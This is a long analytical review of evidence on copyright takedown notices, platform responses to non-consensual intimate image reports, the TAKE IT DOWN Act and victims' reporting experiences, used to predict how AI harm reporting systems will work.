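Urban and colleagues published three studies in 2016 and revised them in 2017. For the first, they surveyed and interviewed 29 online services and several large copyright owners and enforcement firms. Most of the services received few notices and still had people read them. Some of those that received tens of thousands or millions of notices did more than the law required, by filtering uploads or letting favoured senders remove material directly.

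The second study used a random sample of about 1,800 requests from the 108 million. Law students and the researchers compared the work named in each request with the material at the address. In 4.2 per cent of requests, the two clearly didn't match. For example, a request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *House of Usher*. Urban and colleagues estimate that the full collection contained about 4.5 million such mismatches, with a range of 2 million to 7 million. That range is wider than necessary because it uses the margin of error for a share near one half. The standard formula for a share of 4.2 per cent gives about 3.6 million to 5.5 million.

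A further 28.4 per cent of requests raised other doubts:

- About 15 per cent may not have identified the copyrighted work or the offending material well enough.
- About 7 per cent were aimed at material that might qualify as fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism.
- About 2 per cent concerned something other than copyright, such as defamation or a trademark.

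Some requests raised several doubts, and the list omits minor problems. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), the peer-reviewed version, reports that 31 per cent of requests had at least one problem.

Few of these mistakes would have silenced anyone, because more than two-thirds of the requests concerned file-sharing sites, where a link that doesn't match the claimed title often leads to another pirated file. *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015) describes the risk to legitimate expression as relatively low on such sites and higher when senders used the same software against ordinary ones.

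Almost everything in the main sample came from automated senders, so the third study looked at Google Image Search, which received only 33,409 requests in the same six months. Individuals and small businesses sent most of them, mainly about personal websites, blogs and social media. In a random sample of 1,732 requests, 70.2 per cent raised serious doubts. One woman, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, sent 53 per cent of the sample. Without her requests, the share was 36.8 per cent, still higher than in the main sample. The most common problem was a complaint about something other than copyright (15.1 per cent), followed by possible fair use (11.6 per cent) and doubtful ownership (6.1 per cent).

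None of Miller's requests concerned copyright. She alleged that the material was defamatory, harassing or threatening, according to Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critical blog post that suggests she may have been "off her rocker". Urban and colleagues were right to classify her requests as invalid, since the DMCA offers no remedy for harassment, but that classification doesn't establish whether anyone was harassing her. If her complaint was true, a victim of serious harm appears in the copyright record only as a very large number of errors. Any report of AI harm could likewise be recorded only as an error if it is submitted on a form designed for something else.

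The accuracy problem predates automation. Urban and Quilter found that nearly 10 per cent of the notices they read from 2002 to 2005 failed the legal requirements, and another 31 per cent raised serious questions about the copyright claim. Erickson and Kretschmer think accuracy has improved since Google introduced structured forms and a programme for trusted senders. That is plausible for missing signatures and addresses, but filling in a form does not establish whether a video is a parody.

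### The critics' case

Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, object that more than 99.99 per cent of the requests in the 2013 collection went to Google, nearly all of them to its search engine. Removing a search result leaves the material online, and a search engine has no uploader to notify. The results are therefore poor evidence about sites such as YouTube or Facebook, where a removal takes down a user's post. Urban and colleagues give a similar warning about their own data, but many news reports ignored it and applied the figure of nearly 30 per cent to all takedown notices.

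Erickson and Kretschmer followed 1,839 music parodies uploaded to YouTube in 2012. Four years later, 40.8 per cent were gone. Copyright notices accounted for about a third of the removals, or roughly 13 per cent of all the parodies. Many should have qualified for an exception to copyright, though the study could not establish how many uploaders would have won in court.

Madigan and Hartline also doubt that the main sample was random, because Urban and colleagues mention building "tranches" of requests that were of special interest. They seem to have misread the study. Urban and colleagues used tranches to sample a narrow category at random, as in the image-search study, but drew the main sample from the entire collection. According to Nova Southeastern University's post, the results could be off by 7 million requests, but that figure is the upper end of the estimated range for mismatches,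 not the size of the possible error.

Google and the Sloan Foundation helped fund the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed this and state that neither funder saw the results before publication. The Nova post accepts that, but points out that every legal reform they propose would add to the burdens on people who send notices and none would add to those on online services. This is a good reason to read the recommendations sceptically, but it matters less for the counts because the researchers made their data and coding tools available to others.

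The word "questionable" is harder to defend. Madigan and Hartline point out that Google complied with 97.5 per cent of requests, so it could evidently find most of the material the notices supposedly failed to identify. They add that a remix is not fair use just because someone could argue that it is. Both points are sound, so the 28.4 per cent should not be read as the share of requests that Google should have refused.

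Google's compliance rate is also a poor measure of whether requests are valid. According to Karaganis and Urban, almost none of the automated requests received a substantive examination. Services risk damages of up to $150,000 per work if they wrongly leave material up, but almost nothing if they wrongly remove it. Four of the services that Urban and colleagues surveyed removed everything senders asked them to.

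The main sample probably understates errors in some respects. In 26 per cent of cases the material had disappeared before the reviewers could look at it, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld duplicate requests and some of those it had refused. Despite the criticism, the estimate that around one in 25 automated requests to Google in 2013 targeted the wrong material is reasonably firm. Nobody had checked the validity of a further, larger group of requests.

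Services that read their takedown notices reject a far larger share of them than Bing does. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76 per cent of 21 requests, and the discussion site Reddit rejected 62 per cent of 176. Bing accepted 99.71 per cent of the web addresses submitted for removal in the first half of 2026. The services also receive notices from different senders, so the gap doesn't show how many bad requests Bing accepts. Bing's rate also excludes requests that failed a preliminary review by Microsoft.

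### How long a complaint takes

The records document the number of requests much better than the speed of responses. Microsoft's statistics for Bing, for example, don't include waiting times. The best evidence on speed in the observational studies comes from interviews, in which some heavily automated services told Urban and colleagues that they acted on most requests within minutes. Content ID can be faster still, because it can warn an uploader of a likely claim before the video is public, even if the owner of the music doesn't know the video exists.

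Individuals probably wait longer. Several services said that a person always reviews notices from small or first-time senders, because those notices are more often mistaken. At one large service, as many as fifteen people might examine a difficult request. Another sent its hardest cases to a meeting held every two weeks. This scrutiny protects the people whose posts are at stake, but it also puts complainants with no record of accurate complaints in a slower queue, however urgent their complaints are. None of the services gave figures showing how much slower.

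A person whose material was wrongly taken down must wait at least ten business days after sending a counter-notice to get it back. One service called this "an eternity on the Internet". John McCain's presidential campaign had the same problem in October 2008, when YouTube took down several of its advertisements weeks before the election.

Content ID disputes can take longer. According to YouTube, the claimant has 30 days to answer a dispute and another 7 to answer an appeal. If the claimant then demands removal and the uploader sends a counter-notice, the uploader waits another ten business days. Going through every stage could take about seven weeks, not counting time spent preparing documents. If the claimant wants to block the video, eligible uploaders can skip the first stage.

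All these times start with a complaint or a software match, so they leave out the time a victim spends searching. The composer Maria Schneider told Congress that she "must spend countless hours" trying to get illegal copies of her music removed, mostly without success. Large copyright owners use software to search. To measure the wait for removal better, researchers need either to file complaints themselves, as one team did on X, or to have a law with a firm deadline, such as the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act of 2025 sets for intimate images. The DMCA requires only that a service act "expeditiously".

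### Abuse

YouTube calls a removal request abusive when its reviewers reject it as a likely false claim of ownership. YouTube describes several common types of abuser. Impersonators use a false name or email address, and some pretend to be a celebrity or a large company. Competitors complain about legitimate videos that attract the same audience as their own. Reputation managers use copyright complaints to remove allegedly defamatory material. Backdaters copy somebody else's work, give the copy an earlier date and accuse the real creator of copying it.

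The abuse rate depends heavily on who can use the tool. The figures below cover July to December 2023. YouTube's Copyright Match Tool finds possible copies for channels that need it fairly often, and access to the Enterprise Webform is more limited than access to the public webform.

| Tool | Content removed | Rejected as abusive | Rejected as invalid | Removals that uploaders contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
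| Public webform | 86.3% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 94.9% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 98.6% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.5% |

YouTube's webform had an abuse rate of 8.6 per cent in early 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*. The rate was still above 6 per cent in 2025. YouTube uses these figures to justify keeping its most powerful tools from the public. A single bad reference file in Content ID can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID made claims against other channels that had used it, including NASA's.

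Restricting access to the stronger takedown tools protects uploaders from false claims, but it limits the people with the fewest resources to the weakest tool, the webform. Some of them have real grievances that the webform cannot handle. YouTube's "invalid" category includes complaints about privacy, and requests whose senders did not provide enough information even after YouTube asked for it.

These abuse rates include only the attempts that reviewers caught, and the table lists a successful impersonator's request under "content removed". The rate of 0.0 per cent for the Enterprise Webform could mean that approved users are honest, that reviewers trust them, or both. In 2021 the US Department of Justice indicted two men who had allegedly taken millions of dollars in advertising revenue by posing as copyright owners on YouTube. People can use the public webform to remove a video but not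 to divert its revenue, so this kind of fraud requires access to the more restricted system.

Nearly every smaller service that Urban and colleagues interviewed had stories of people using copyright complaints to harass competitors, settle personal disputes or silence critics. As early as 2002, notices from the Church of Scientology led Google to remove search results for a site that criticised the church. Google restored the results after a public outcry and began sending the notices it received to the archive that later became Lumen.

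One service said that men accused of abuse by their former wives had filed copyright complaints about pictures the women had posted. To get her pictures back, a woman had to send a counter-notice containing her name and address, which the service would pass on to the man who had complained. If she protected herself by not responding, the record would show an uncontested removal.

The law allows victims of false notices to sue. In 2004 a federal court in California held that Diebold, a maker of voting machines, had misused the DMCA to suppress embarrassing documents. But a claimant must prove that the sender knowingly misrepresented the facts, and can recover only actual losses. Most services told Urban and colleagues that such a case would cost more than it could return.

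### Why so few people contest a removal

Only one service in the first study received more than a handful of counter-notices a year, and many received none, including some that handled thousands of notices. The two samples of Google requests also contained no counter-notices, but that is weaker evidence because the law doesn't require search engines to tell website owners about complaints. Many owners may never have known about them.

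In YouTube's later figures, contesting is less rare where ordinary people are on both sides. In 2025 uploaders sent about 267,000 counter-notices, covering 9.9 per cent of webform removals, but disputed only 0.51 per cent of Content ID claims. The rates differ partly because a Content ID claim usually takes an uploader's revenue rather than removing the video.

YouTube published a full count of what happened to Content ID claims from the second half of 2023:

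| Stage | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,016,137,305 | Uploaders contested 0.4% |
| Ordinary disputes | 4,180,335 | 66% succeeded |
| Failed disputes | 1,405,147 | Uploaders appealed 6% |
| Appeals, including those that skipped the dispute stage | 179,008 | 54% succeeded |
| Removals after a failed appeal | 13,486 | Uploaders sent counter-notices for 22% |

The third and fourth rows show that most appeals succeeded, yet 94 per cent of uploaders who lost a dispute did not appeal. Some probably recognised that they had no case, but it would be surprising if the 6 per cent who appealed had nearly all the good cases.

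A successful dispute doesn't prove that the original claim was wrong. The uploader wins if the claimant withdraws or fails to answer within 30 days, and in a small study, 21 of 29 successful disputes ended because the deadline passed. In 2025 uploaders won about 67 per cent of 12.8 million disputes, so claimants abandoned roughly 8.7 million claims. That is 0.35 per cent of all Content ID claims, but the error rate could be much higher. If uploaders disputed only one in ten of the claims they could have overturned, for example, the share open to being overturned would be about 3.5 per cent.

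The services told Urban and colleagues that most users know little copyright law and find the notices frightening, and that a counter-notice exposes them to a lawsuit from a company with far better lawyers. Users may still object when they could lose an account. At one service that closes accounts after three complaints, they typically ignore the first two and fight the third. In an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec (2018), providers tended to remove too much and creators likewise tended not to object. A different procedure for resolving disputes led to fewer mistakes.

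Nova Southeastern University's post offers a less sympathetic explanation for why targets stay silent. It argues that many people whose material is taken down did infringe copyright, and that reposting the file is easier than filling in a form. It also notes that Urban and colleagues interviewed nobody who had been the target of a notice, so their account of the silence is second-hand. Both points are fair, and the records don't show how many targets stay silent because they infringed and how many because they are afraid.

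People who object do not always have the best cases. One copyright owner who had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years received seven counter-notices. Two resulted from the owner's administrative errors, and five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that expected never to face an American lawsuit. Objections can also fail for procedural reasons. In late 2023 YouTube forwarded 21 per cent of counter-notices to the claimant and rejected 76 per cent, typically because the uploader had omitted a legally required detail or had not explained any right to use the material.

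For AI harms too, an absence of complaints is not reliable evidence that a decision was right. Uploaders are at least told what happened and how to object, but someone refused a loan by an AI system may be told neither.

### Valid claims that nobody filed

If a photographer never discovers that a shop has copied her picture, takedown records will contain no complaint from her. Urban and colleagues measured error rates among complaints that people made, so those rates can't be used to estimate how many valid complaints were never made.

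Some complaints are also missing from the published figures. Google describes its data as a "partial historical record" that covers requests sent through its webform and includes more than 95 per cent of the total volume. Volume is a poor guide to how many people are missing, because individuals made only 0.2 per cent of requests in 2012. The excluded requests, less than 5 per cent of the volume, could include most of the individuals who complained.

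Finding unfiled claims requires knowing about infringements independently of the complaints. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) came close to this in a preliminary draft, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*. They uploaded music whose copyright status they had checked and recorded which uploads Content ID flagged. It flagged works represented by major record labels about 90 per cent of the time, but other works only about 50 per cent of the time. It also flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should not have flagged.

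YouTube's own statistics wouldn't show the gap between the labels, because they count claims but not missed matches. Some smaller owners may have decided that Content ID wasn't worth the fees and paperwork, and others may have registered only part of their catalogue, so the gap doesn't prove that YouTube shut them out. Owners can still use the webform if Content ID misses their music, but they have to find the video first.

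Arnórsson and colleagues could measure these omissions because they knew which works they had uploaded and could check who owned them. There is no comparable list of people harmed by AI, so a researcher who wants to count those who never complained usually has to ask them.

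## What happens when researchers file test reports

The complaints in takedown records differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why one succeeded and another failed. Researchers can avoid this problem by filing complaints themselves. They then know whether each complaint is true, when they sent it and how long the platform took to act.

### One picture, two forms

*Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways a woman could report a nude picture of herself on X in 2024. She could fill in a form for non-consensual nudity, which X's rules prohibit, or send a DMCA notice if she owned the copyright.

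The researchers used an AI model to create nude pictures of five women who don't exist, and ran the faces through face-recognition and reverse-image searches to check that they didn't resemble anyone real. Ten new accounts each posted all five pictures, for 50 posts in total. The researchers left the posts up for at least ten days to give X a chance to find them without a report, but it did not. Then five more accounts, one for each invented woman, reported 25 of the posts as non-consensual nudity and, a week later, the other 25 as copyright infringement.

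X removed all 25 posts reported for copyright within 25 hours, taking 20.3 hours on average. In the three weeks after the other reports, it removed none of the 25 posts reported as non-consensual nudity, and it didn't reply to those reports. It temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted the pictures in the copyright group. It took no action against the other five accounts, although its policy is to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posts such images.

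Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (2026), a University of Michigan news article, quotes the study's lead author as concluding that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies".

### Other explanations for the gap

The two kinds of report differed in length and tone as well as legal basis. The nudity report stated in three short sentences that the picture showed the sender, that she did not consent, and that X should remove it immediately. The copyright notice began in much the same way but continued with a long passage of legal language, including a declaration under penalty of perjury. X's staff or software may have responded to the length or the tone. A pilot test counts somewhat against this explanation. When Li and colleagues sent a brief copyright notice, X didn't remove the picture but did ask for more information, which it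 didn't do for any of the 25 nudity reports.

Identification is a more serious problem, and the study does not discuss it. According to the study's comparison of the two forms, X's nudity form required official identification and its copyright form did not. Li and colleagues don't explain what identification they supplied for women who didn't exist. If X set the reports aside because the documents were missing or unconvincing, the experiment measured the effect of the identification requirement as well as the effect of the law. Real victims would face the same requirement, but those who could supply a passport might do better than the invented women did.

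The researchers filed the nudity reports a week before the copyright notices, but a change at X between the two weeks probably doesn't explain the difference. The nudity reports were still open when X was removing the posts reported for copyright within a day, and they stayed open for about two weeks after that. A temporary backlog should have cleared by then. X even left up copies of the same five pictures that it had just removed elsewhere.

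The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 25 removals may reflect only five decisions. X removed all the copies of each woman's picture within minutes of one another, so it apparently handled the copyright notices in batches. The average wait ranged from 13.3 hours for one woman to 24.2 for another. Li and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 34 posts, but a standard calculation of that kind treats every post as independent.

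The gap is too large to attribute to luck, even if X made only ten decisions, one for each woman on each form. If the form made no difference, the chance that all five removals would come from copyright reports is 1 in 252.

The zero removal rate for nudity reports is less certain. If 25 independent reports all fail, the true success rate is probably no higher than 11 per cent (a one-sided 95 per cent limit). With only five independent reports, all of which fail, the limit rises to 45 per cent. So X may have acted on a substantial share of nudity reports in 2024 but happened to ignore these.

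The accounts that sent the reports were new and had no profile pictures, which might have made X suspicious. But the same five accounts sent both kinds of report, so this can't explain why only one kind worked.

X may also have found the nudity reports harder to judge. It allows adults to post consensual nudity, and the test posts carried hashtags such as "#porn", so a reviewer could not tell from the picture whether the woman had agreed to it. A reviewer can't tell from a picture who owns the copyright either, but the DMCA gives a platform a strong reason to accept the sender's signed statement. In 2024, no federal law gave X a similar reason to believe a woman who reported a nude picture of herself. This supports the study's conclusion about legal pressure and suggests that the pressure works by making it safer for a platform to act before it is sure.

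The experiment provides limited evidence about low-visibility victims because it varied the legal route and held the victims' visibility constant, at close to zero. The posts averaged about eight views each and had no likes or comments. X might have acted much faster on a picture of a celebrity, or on one with a million views, but the study could not have detected this. X did remove pictures that hardly anyone had seen when the complaint relied on a statute, so low visibility doesn't always prevent removal. All five women were young and white. Li and colleagues chose this to keep differences in treatment by race from confusing the comparison, so the results don't show whether X treats other victims worse.

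Separating these explanations would take a larger experiment, with dozens of different faces and both kinds of report worded similarly and filed on the same day. Researchers could test visibility by varying who reports the picture instead of how widely it spreads, for example by filing some reports from established accounts with many followers and others from new accounts with none. That would avoid spreading sexual images any further.

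### Complaints that should have failed

The copyright notices in the X audit were false, signed in the names of women who did not exist and with street addresses the researchers had generated at random. X accepted all 25, so the audit shows that X did little to check them, as well as how quickly a copyright complaint can work.

Two older experiments used deliberately false complaints. In 2003, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two web pages, one in Britain and one in the United States. They complained, in the name of an invented Mill foundation, that the pages infringed its copyright, although the text was clearly in the public domain. *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004) reports that the British provider removed the page within 24 hours. The American provider asked for a declaration of good faith, and the researchers stopped because theirs would have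 been fraudulent. Erickson and Kretschmer describe the outcome as removal in nearly all cases, which is hard to reconcile with one removal out of two.

Sjoera Nas, of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a larger version in 2004 with ten Dutch internet providers. The text was an 1871 political fable by Multatuli, who died in 1887, and a line at the bottom stated that it was in the public domain. The complaint came from a Hotmail address, in the name of a literary society that did not exist.

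Seven of the ten providers took the fable down. The fastest did so within three hours and told its customer that the infringement was "a fact". Another sent the complainant the customer's address, telephone number and year of birth without being asked. Two first asked the complainant to fill in a questionnaire, then accepted answers that included the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall.

With a sample of only ten, the result is consistent with a true removal rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The imaginary customer also never answered the providers' warnings, because Nas wanted to see what providers would decide on their own. Most real customers would probably have replied or removed the text themselves.

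Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL showed any sign of having looked at the page and noticed that the copyright had expired, and it had ignored the first two complaints. UPC refused to act because it could not verify a sender with a Hotmail address. Freeler sent only automatic replies. A real author with a Hotmail account would have got no further with UPC than the impostor did, and might have waited indefinitely for Freeler to respond.

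A test that uses only false complaints can't distinguish a careful provider from a negligent one that ignores every complaint. If the test uses only valid complaints, a provider that believes everything will pass. X removed everything reported on one form and nothing reported on the other, and neither result suggests that anyone judged the complaints on their merits.

Fiala and Husovec's experiment examined the economic incentives in a takedown system, and its providers also removed too much. Erickson and Kretschmer report that the alternative dispute process it tested left creators better off financially. An experiment like this can't reproduce the fear of a lawsuit from a large company, but it suggests that incentives alone can produce too many removals, even without dishonest complainants or careless staff.

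### A 48-hour deadline for intimate images

The X audit compared a federal law with a company policy. Since then, the U.S. Congress has created a federal removal process for non-consensual intimate imagery. Its *TAKE IT DOWN Act* became law on 19 May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up the process. The Act covers real and AI-generated images, and the person pictured has the right to complain, no matter who took the picture. It therefore helps people whom copyright law leaves out, such as a woman whose former partner took the photograph.

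| | DMCA notice | Take It Down request |
|---|---|---|
| Who may send it | The copyright owner or an agent | The person depicted or someone authorised to act for them |
| Deadline for removal | "Expeditiously" | As soon as possible, and within 48 hours |
| Other copies | Only the material that the notice identifies | Reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies |
| Who can act if the platform does nothing | The copyright owner, by suing | The Federal Trade Commission |
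| Uploader's right to restoration | Yes, after a valid counter-notice | None |
| Penalty for a knowingly false complaint | Damages | None in the Act |

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US consumer protection regulator. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's summary of the rules, says a platform that fails to comply faces civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that the Act has no process for counter-notices or restoring material. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, a commentary on a technology policy blog, adds that the Act has no penalty for requests made in bad faith. The Act does protect a platform that removes lawful material in good faith.

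Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that this combination creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is especially worried about complaints that target trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech. The Dutch experiment partly supports her concern, because most providers in it removed lawful material under less legal pressure than the Act applies.

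The case for removing pictures quickly is also strong, because a platform can restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake but can't make people forget an intimate one. Li and colleagues cite research showing that attention to online content peaks within 30 hours. If so, even a platform that meets the 48-hour deadline may act after much of the damage is done.

The X audit may not predict how well the Act will work, because the Act and copyright law are enforced differently. A record company can sue a platform that ignores its notices. Under the Act, a victim whose request goes unanswered can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to pursue the platform. Platforms may take the new duty less seriously if the FTC seldom pursues them.

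The duty to remove identical copies addresses a real problem. In a pilot test for the X audit, reporting one picture did not lead X to remove a duplicate, even when the same account had posted both. But the duty doesn't cover different fakes of the same woman, which someone with an image generator can easily produce in large numbers. As Techdirt notes, she or her agent would have to keep reporting them. The Act's definition of an intimate image also excludes some sexualised pictures, including the bikini deepfakes that Grok produced in early 2026.

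### What has happened since May 2026

Indicator looked for ways to report AI-generated intimate images on 16 apps and platforms, checking each three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report the images on all of them except Apple's App Store. On five of the 16, including the App Store, it could not find a link for people who weren't logged in, although two of the five companies said they would offer one from 19 May.

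Someone whose picture is on a platform where she has no account may therefore have to join it before she can complain. Under the FTC's guidance, as summarised on the law blog Inside Privacy, the Act also protects people without accounts. The FTC advises platforms to make requests easy to submit and to give each one a tracking number. The Act itself is less specific about how to design the process. Branum (2025) argued in *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* that the Act's ambiguous requirements leave companies wide latitude.

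Victims also have to find the form. A review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, found that ads for paid removal services can push the free forms further down the search results. A form also isn't much help against images that circulate in private groups, which victims can't see.

Indicator checked only the forms, so a platform could pass while ignoring every request. X already had a form for reporting non-consensual nudity in 2024.

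The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms on the day the removal duty took effect. A day later it sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The FTC told them they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. A missing form is the easiest breach to find, because anyone can look for it. A missed deadline is normally visible only to the victim and the platform, so the FTC will seldom learn of one unless the victim also complains to the FTC. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (FTC, 2026), a consumer alert published in September, explains how to do that. The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against a platform under the Act.

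Prosecutors have been more active. By the time of Inside Privacy's summary, the Justice Department had secured one conviction under the Act's criminal provisions and announced two arrests. In June 2026 it also seized domains that had published forged sexual images of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). These actions targeted people and sites that publish the images, so they aren't evidence about how platforms treat requests. The women's fame may have contributed to the seizure, but a single case isn't enough to establish that.

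Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the X audit since the Act took effect. Platforms don't have to publish statistics on removal requests. Techdirt suggests several that would help, including the number of requests, the share that platforms reject, the average time to removal and the number of removals later reversed. Unless platforms volunteer these figures, the Act won't produce anything like the copyright records, and outsiders will have to rely on tests. But the Act protects identifiable individuals, so a platform that ignored a test request from an invented woman might not have broken the law, even though it had no way of knowing she didn't exist.

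### Four predictions for AI harm reporting

Copyright records and these experiments suggest four predictions about systems for reporting AI harm. Some have much better support than others.

Companies will respond to complaints according to their legal duties more than the severity of the harm. The main evidence is the X audit, in which complaints about the same pictures succeeded only when a law backed them. But the audit held severity constant, so it can't show that law matters more than severity. Publicity can also substitute for a legal duty. xAI disabled Grok within a day of its antisemitic posts, although no takedown deadline applied. The prediction would be wrong if AI companies handled serious complaints that no law covers as quickly as minor complaints that a law covers.

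Organisations that report repeatedly will send most of the reports. They already do in copyright, and Techdirt expects the business of filing Take It Down requests on victims' behalf to grow. For AI harm, the frequent reporters might be law firms, campaign groups or security researchers. They should dominate less where each report needs a different injured person, because software can't find willing complainants in bulk the way it finds infringing links. Low-visibility victims could even benefit from frequent reporters, because a campaign group may report on behalf of people who would never fill in a form.

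If reports are easy to make and nobody checks them, many will be mistaken or dishonest. X and seven of the ten Dutch providers acted on false complaints, and the copyright records contain many questionable notices. How far this applies to AI depends on what a report can achieve. A false entry in an incident database might embarrass a company, but it doesn't remove anything, so a liar has less to gain from it than from a takedown. A liar would have much more to gain if a report could get a rival's product withdrawn or an enemy's account closed.

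Forms with demanding requirements will deter the claimants in the weakest position. X's copyright form, for example, required a name and street address, and X forwarded them to the person who had posted the picture. A woman who is afraid of that person has good reason not to file. Others may give up because they have no account, no identity document or little English. This is the prediction that the experiments support least. The researchers completed every form and never had to decide whether complaining was worth the risk, so interviews with victims are better evidence.

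Demanding more proof is the obvious defence against false reports, but it can also shut out the weakest claimants. UPC's distrust of Hotmail would have stopped an honest author as well as an impostor. XS4ALL avoided that mistake by reading the page, which takes staff time and puts more of the checking on the provider. None of the other nine Dutch providers gave any sign of having read it.

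## What victims say about reporting, and how many never do

A few studies have asked victims how they decided whether to report a harm and what happened when they did. Most of this evidence comes from people whose intimate images were shared without consent, and most of the images were real photographs. It is therefore poor evidence about whether victims notice AI's role in a harm, but better evidence about what can go wrong once they know about the harm and want it to stop.

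### Thirteen people who reported

For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (2025), Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues interviewed 13 US adults between April and August 2025 about reporting such images. They recruited through Instagram advertisements, university research lists, an advocacy organisation and social media accounts popular with survivors. They favoured people who had dealt with several platforms, but included some who had sent only one report. The lead author also led the X audit.

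Some participants could not fit what had happened to them into the reporting form. Somebody stole one participant's erotic photographs, impersonated the participant on Instagram and set up a website to solicit sex from the participant's followers. Instagram listed impersonation, harassment and inappropriate content as separate categories, and the participant searched online for the one most likely to get a response. They reported the account every day and asked at least ten friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled the account for three days.

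Others protected themselves in ways that made reporting harder. A teenager repeatedly blocked and unblocked a man who was threatening to share nude photos of her, and Reddit then would not let her report him. On Discord, a chat service, she deleted abusive messages because they were hard to look at, and lost the evidence she needed for a report. When she reported someone there for offering her money for sexual images, moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment". She later gave Reddit only part of her story because she feared another ban, so her complaint understated the abuse.

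Reporting could also require victims to look at the pictures again. One participant no longer had copies of the nude photographs stolen from their Snapchat account, so to ask Google to remove links to them, they had to find the pictures on the abusive websites and take screenshots. The websites kept putting the pictures back, and the participant completed Google's form four to six times, about every two or three days.

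Ten of the 13 participants said how long it took before they could stop reporting. Three stopped within a day, and the other seven took between several months and about three years. Two more were still reporting when the researchers interviewed them. The three quick cases all involved people who were under 18 at the time. This fits the earlier evidence that platforms respond to legal pressure, since the law is much stricter about sexual images of children. But those cases date from 2011 to 2018, and the participants were recalling them years later.

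Platforms were more responsive when a lawyer intervened, but only a few participants had one. One woman's lawyer still needed almost seven weeks and lawsuits in more than one state to find out from Instagram who was sending her pictures to people she knew.

Thirteen interviews can show that an obstacle exists, but not how many people it stops. Someone whose picture Instagram removed within an hour would have been less likely to answer the advertisement, as would someone too ashamed to discuss it. The analysis also started from a 12-item questionnaire about the ways institutions fail people who depend on them, so it was more likely to find failures than successes.

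Everyone in the study had at least begun to report, which Qiwei and colleagues call an important limitation. Several participants had decided not to report again after bad experiences, so the interviews offer some evidence about why people give up. People who never found or looked for the form may have had different reasons for not reporting.

### Seven reporting systems

The participants' complaints about forms are easier to check than their reasons for giving up, because anyone can open the forms. For *Mapping the Burden*, a Harvard study, Harlan, Jo and Crockett went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026.

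All seven platforms had at least one way to report without an account, although most required one to use the reporting button inside the app. Some discouraged reporting without an account. Snapchat warned that leaving out a username might limit its investigation, and Google encouraged people to sign in for faster help. The login requirement is still less of a barrier than it first appears, if victims can find the right form. Several platforms had more than one form and didn't explain which was better, and Snapchat asked people to use two.

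A victim also has to search for the images on each platform separately. Harlan and colleagues warn that these searches can push the images higher in search results, and that an abusive partner with spyware on her phone may see the searches. A free service called StopNCII reduces the need for repeated reports. It computes a digital fingerprint of the image on the victim's own device and sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can then block matching copies. But the victim must have a copy of the image, and she may not have one if it is an AI-generated fake she has only heard about. The fingerprint may also fail to match if someone alters the fake.

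The platforms' reporting categories were inconsistent. Reddit listed "Non-consensual intimate media" among its main options, while Facebook and Instagram put it under "Bullying, harassment or abuse" or "Adult content". Snapchat's option was "They leaked/are threatening to leak my nudes", which doesn't describe a fake because the victim never had a nude picture for anyone to leak. X's policy covered images that were taken, or appeared to have been taken, without consent, but didn't mention images made with AI.

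These categories also affect what outsiders can count. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes figures for "Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity" that combine consensual and non-consensual images. A victim can therefore report a picture to Instagram, get it removed and still not appear in any published count of victims.

This kind of walkthrough can't show how many people abandon a form halfway, which only the platforms know. Harlan and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers doing the walkthrough don't feel the urgency or distress of a real victim. They cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, in which more than half of those who reported intimate image abuse received no response from the platform. Forty-one per cent had reported content more than three times.

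### People who tell nobody

Mclocklin, Kellezi and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure Decisions and Help-Seeking Experiences*, tried to reach people who had kept quiet. Their posters avoided the words "victim" and "revenge porn", and they advertised on social media and through universities as well as charities. Of the 31 UK adults they interviewed, 23 had told friends or family and seven had had contact with the police. Six had told nobody.

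Surveys that Mclocklin and colleagues cite found much higher rates of silence. Between 31 and 73 per cent of victims had told nobody, and no more than 10 per cent had gone to the police or another formal service. So even a study that looked for silent victims recruited proportionally fewer of them than the surveys did. People who hide an experience from their friends may also hide it from researchers.

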